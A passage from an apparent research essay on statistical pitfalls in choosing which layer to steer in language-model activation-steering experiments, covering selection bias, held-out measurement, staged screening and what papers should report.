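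The results are also oddly consistent. In all 60 combinations of model, behaviour and setting, the layer chosen by the full sweep did at least as well on the test examples as the best of the top three, which did at least as well as the top layer. Hundia and colleagues say they made every selection on validation data. If so, chance should have reversed the order in a few cases. If test scores influenced which layer counted as best, the shortcut's true disadvantage would be smaller than the table suggests.

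With few training pairs, $d'$ can be high by chance. Suppose the activations vary equally in $D$ directions and the behaviour makes no difference to them. A vector built from $N$ pairs will still separate the examples in those pairs, with a $d'$ of about $\sqrt{2D/N}$. For $D = 300$, that is 1.4 with 300 pairs and 5.5 with 20. Computing $d'$ on pairs that weren't used to build the vector avoids this.

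Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose nearly the opposite criterion. They take the difference between the two activations in each training pair and score a layer by the length of the shortest network connecting all these differences as points. The score is high when the differences vary a lot. They prove that if the group averages stay fixed and the examples become more variable, the score rises while discriminability falls.

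They tested it on six personality-related behaviours, with about 700 training pairs and 100 held-out examples per behaviour and a fixed steering strength. One competitor, here called discriminability, ranks layers in the same order as $d'$ if both use the same activations. Another, LayerNavigator, also considers how consistently the pairs' differences point along the vector. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in per cent, after steering at one layer:

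| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit-length differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

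Discriminability did worse than a random layer in three of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with Hundia and colleagues' results. They tuned the strength at each layer and excluded the first ten layers, and either difference could contribute to the disagreement. In the two largest Qwen models, steering at a single layer had almost no effect, so no ranking of layers could have helped much.

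A reader who chooses between the two versions of TopoSteer by their test results is again selecting on the test set. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons with one to three layers, tied in one and lost in four. That tally fits the version that scales every difference to unit length. The version they present as the main method won seven, tied one and lost seven.

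Results from steering on validation examples still seem to contain information that these rankings miss. A method that learned to choose layers from steered validation runs averaged 81.3 per cent over one to three layers, against 78.9 for TopoSteer. It also chose layers separately for each input, which may explain part of its lead.

### Fixing the layer in advance

The experimenter can test a single layer, taken from an earlier paper on the same model or from other behaviours they have already studied, and use all 40 examples to measure its effect. With only one candidate, selection does not inflate the estimate, and the interval narrows to ±0.31.

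Fixing the layer in advance risks regret, the loss in effect from not using the best layer. In the worked example, choosing on 20 examples finds a site with an average effect of 0.58, and a fixed layer would have to be roughly among the best three of the 32 to match it. That is plausible for a model in which most behaviours favour the same layer, as Raj found in Mistral, but optimistic for a new model.

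### Screening many sites and confirming a few

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) used a staged version of the held-out method to find prompt wordings that made a model most and least likely to give a certain answer. For two openly available models, they began with the 40 most promising prompts in each direction and sampled 48 answers to each. They kept the best two, sampled 100 more answers to each, and chose the more extreme one. Then they sampled another 100 answers to that prompt and reported only those.

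Each stage uses fresh answers, so the final figure is unbiased for that prompt. The last stage removes only a little inflation. If two prompts each produced the answer half the time, the higher of their two scores on 100 answers would be about 3 percentage points too high on average. Most of the risk of inflation comes from choosing among 40 prompts on the first 48 answers.

They used smaller samples for some commercial models. One search screened 40 prompts per direction with 10 answers each and confirmed two with 48, but still reported the winner's result on 100 new answers. The confirmation stage always produces a winner, unlike the select-then-confirm rule in prompt loops, so a small sample can't cause every improvement to be rejected.

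A steering experimenter could screen 32 layers on 10 prompts, test the best four on 10 more, and measure the steering effect at the winning layer on the last 20. Choosing the layer this way would take 360 model runs, instead of the 640 needed to test every layer on all of the first 20 prompts. But it wouldn't save any prompts, since each one can be used to test every layer. Screening therefore helps most when the main limit is running the model or judging its answers. When prompts are scarce, testing all 32 layers on the first 20 prompts is at least as good, as long as the last 20 are used only for measuring.

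### Does splitting waste scarce examples?

Splitting a set of only 40 examples leaves even fewer for choosing a site and measuring its effect, and it makes the estimate from a single experiment only slightly more accurate. In the worked example, the uncorrected score from all 40 examples differs from the chosen site's true effect by 0.24 (root mean square), while a score from 20 held-out examples differs by 0.22.

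The uncorrected score, though, is 0.20 too high on average, and averaging over many such papers won't remove that bias. The held-out score is too low as often as too high, and its interval shows how imprecise it is. Shrinkage would be off by only 0.12 if the experimenter knew the average and spread of the true effects, but they have to estimate both from the same sweep.

Choosing the site on fewer examples causes a small loss that is mostly avoidable. If two sites' average effects differ by 0.1 and the per-example difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse site is chosen 19 per cent of the time with 20 examples and 10 per cent of the time with 40. Using 20 examples instead of 40 therefore reduces the effect by less than 0.01 on average. Cross-validation avoids this loss because the final choice uses every example.

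Statisticians are also looking for ways to choose an option and estimate its effect from the same data without a fixed split. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a controlled amount of randomness to the choice, so that the winner's score still carries usable information about its true effect. They report that this method chooses nearly as well as taking the highest scores and gives shorter intervals than existing methods.

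For most sweeps with about 40 examples, the best compromise is probably to cross-validate the site-selection procedure, choose the final site using all the examples, and report the estimate as describing the procedure. If a paper's main claim is the effect at one named site, holding out half the examples to measure that effect is worth having fewer for choosing the site.

### What to report

A reader can judge how much a search may have inflated an effect if the paper gives:

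- the number of configurations tried, including those from pilots and abandoned versions, and the rule for picking the winner;
- the number of examples used to choose, and how many distinct prompts they came from;
- the winner's effect on those examples and on held-out ones, with the same measure for both;
- an interval for the held-out effect, and whether it describes one site or the whole selection procedure.
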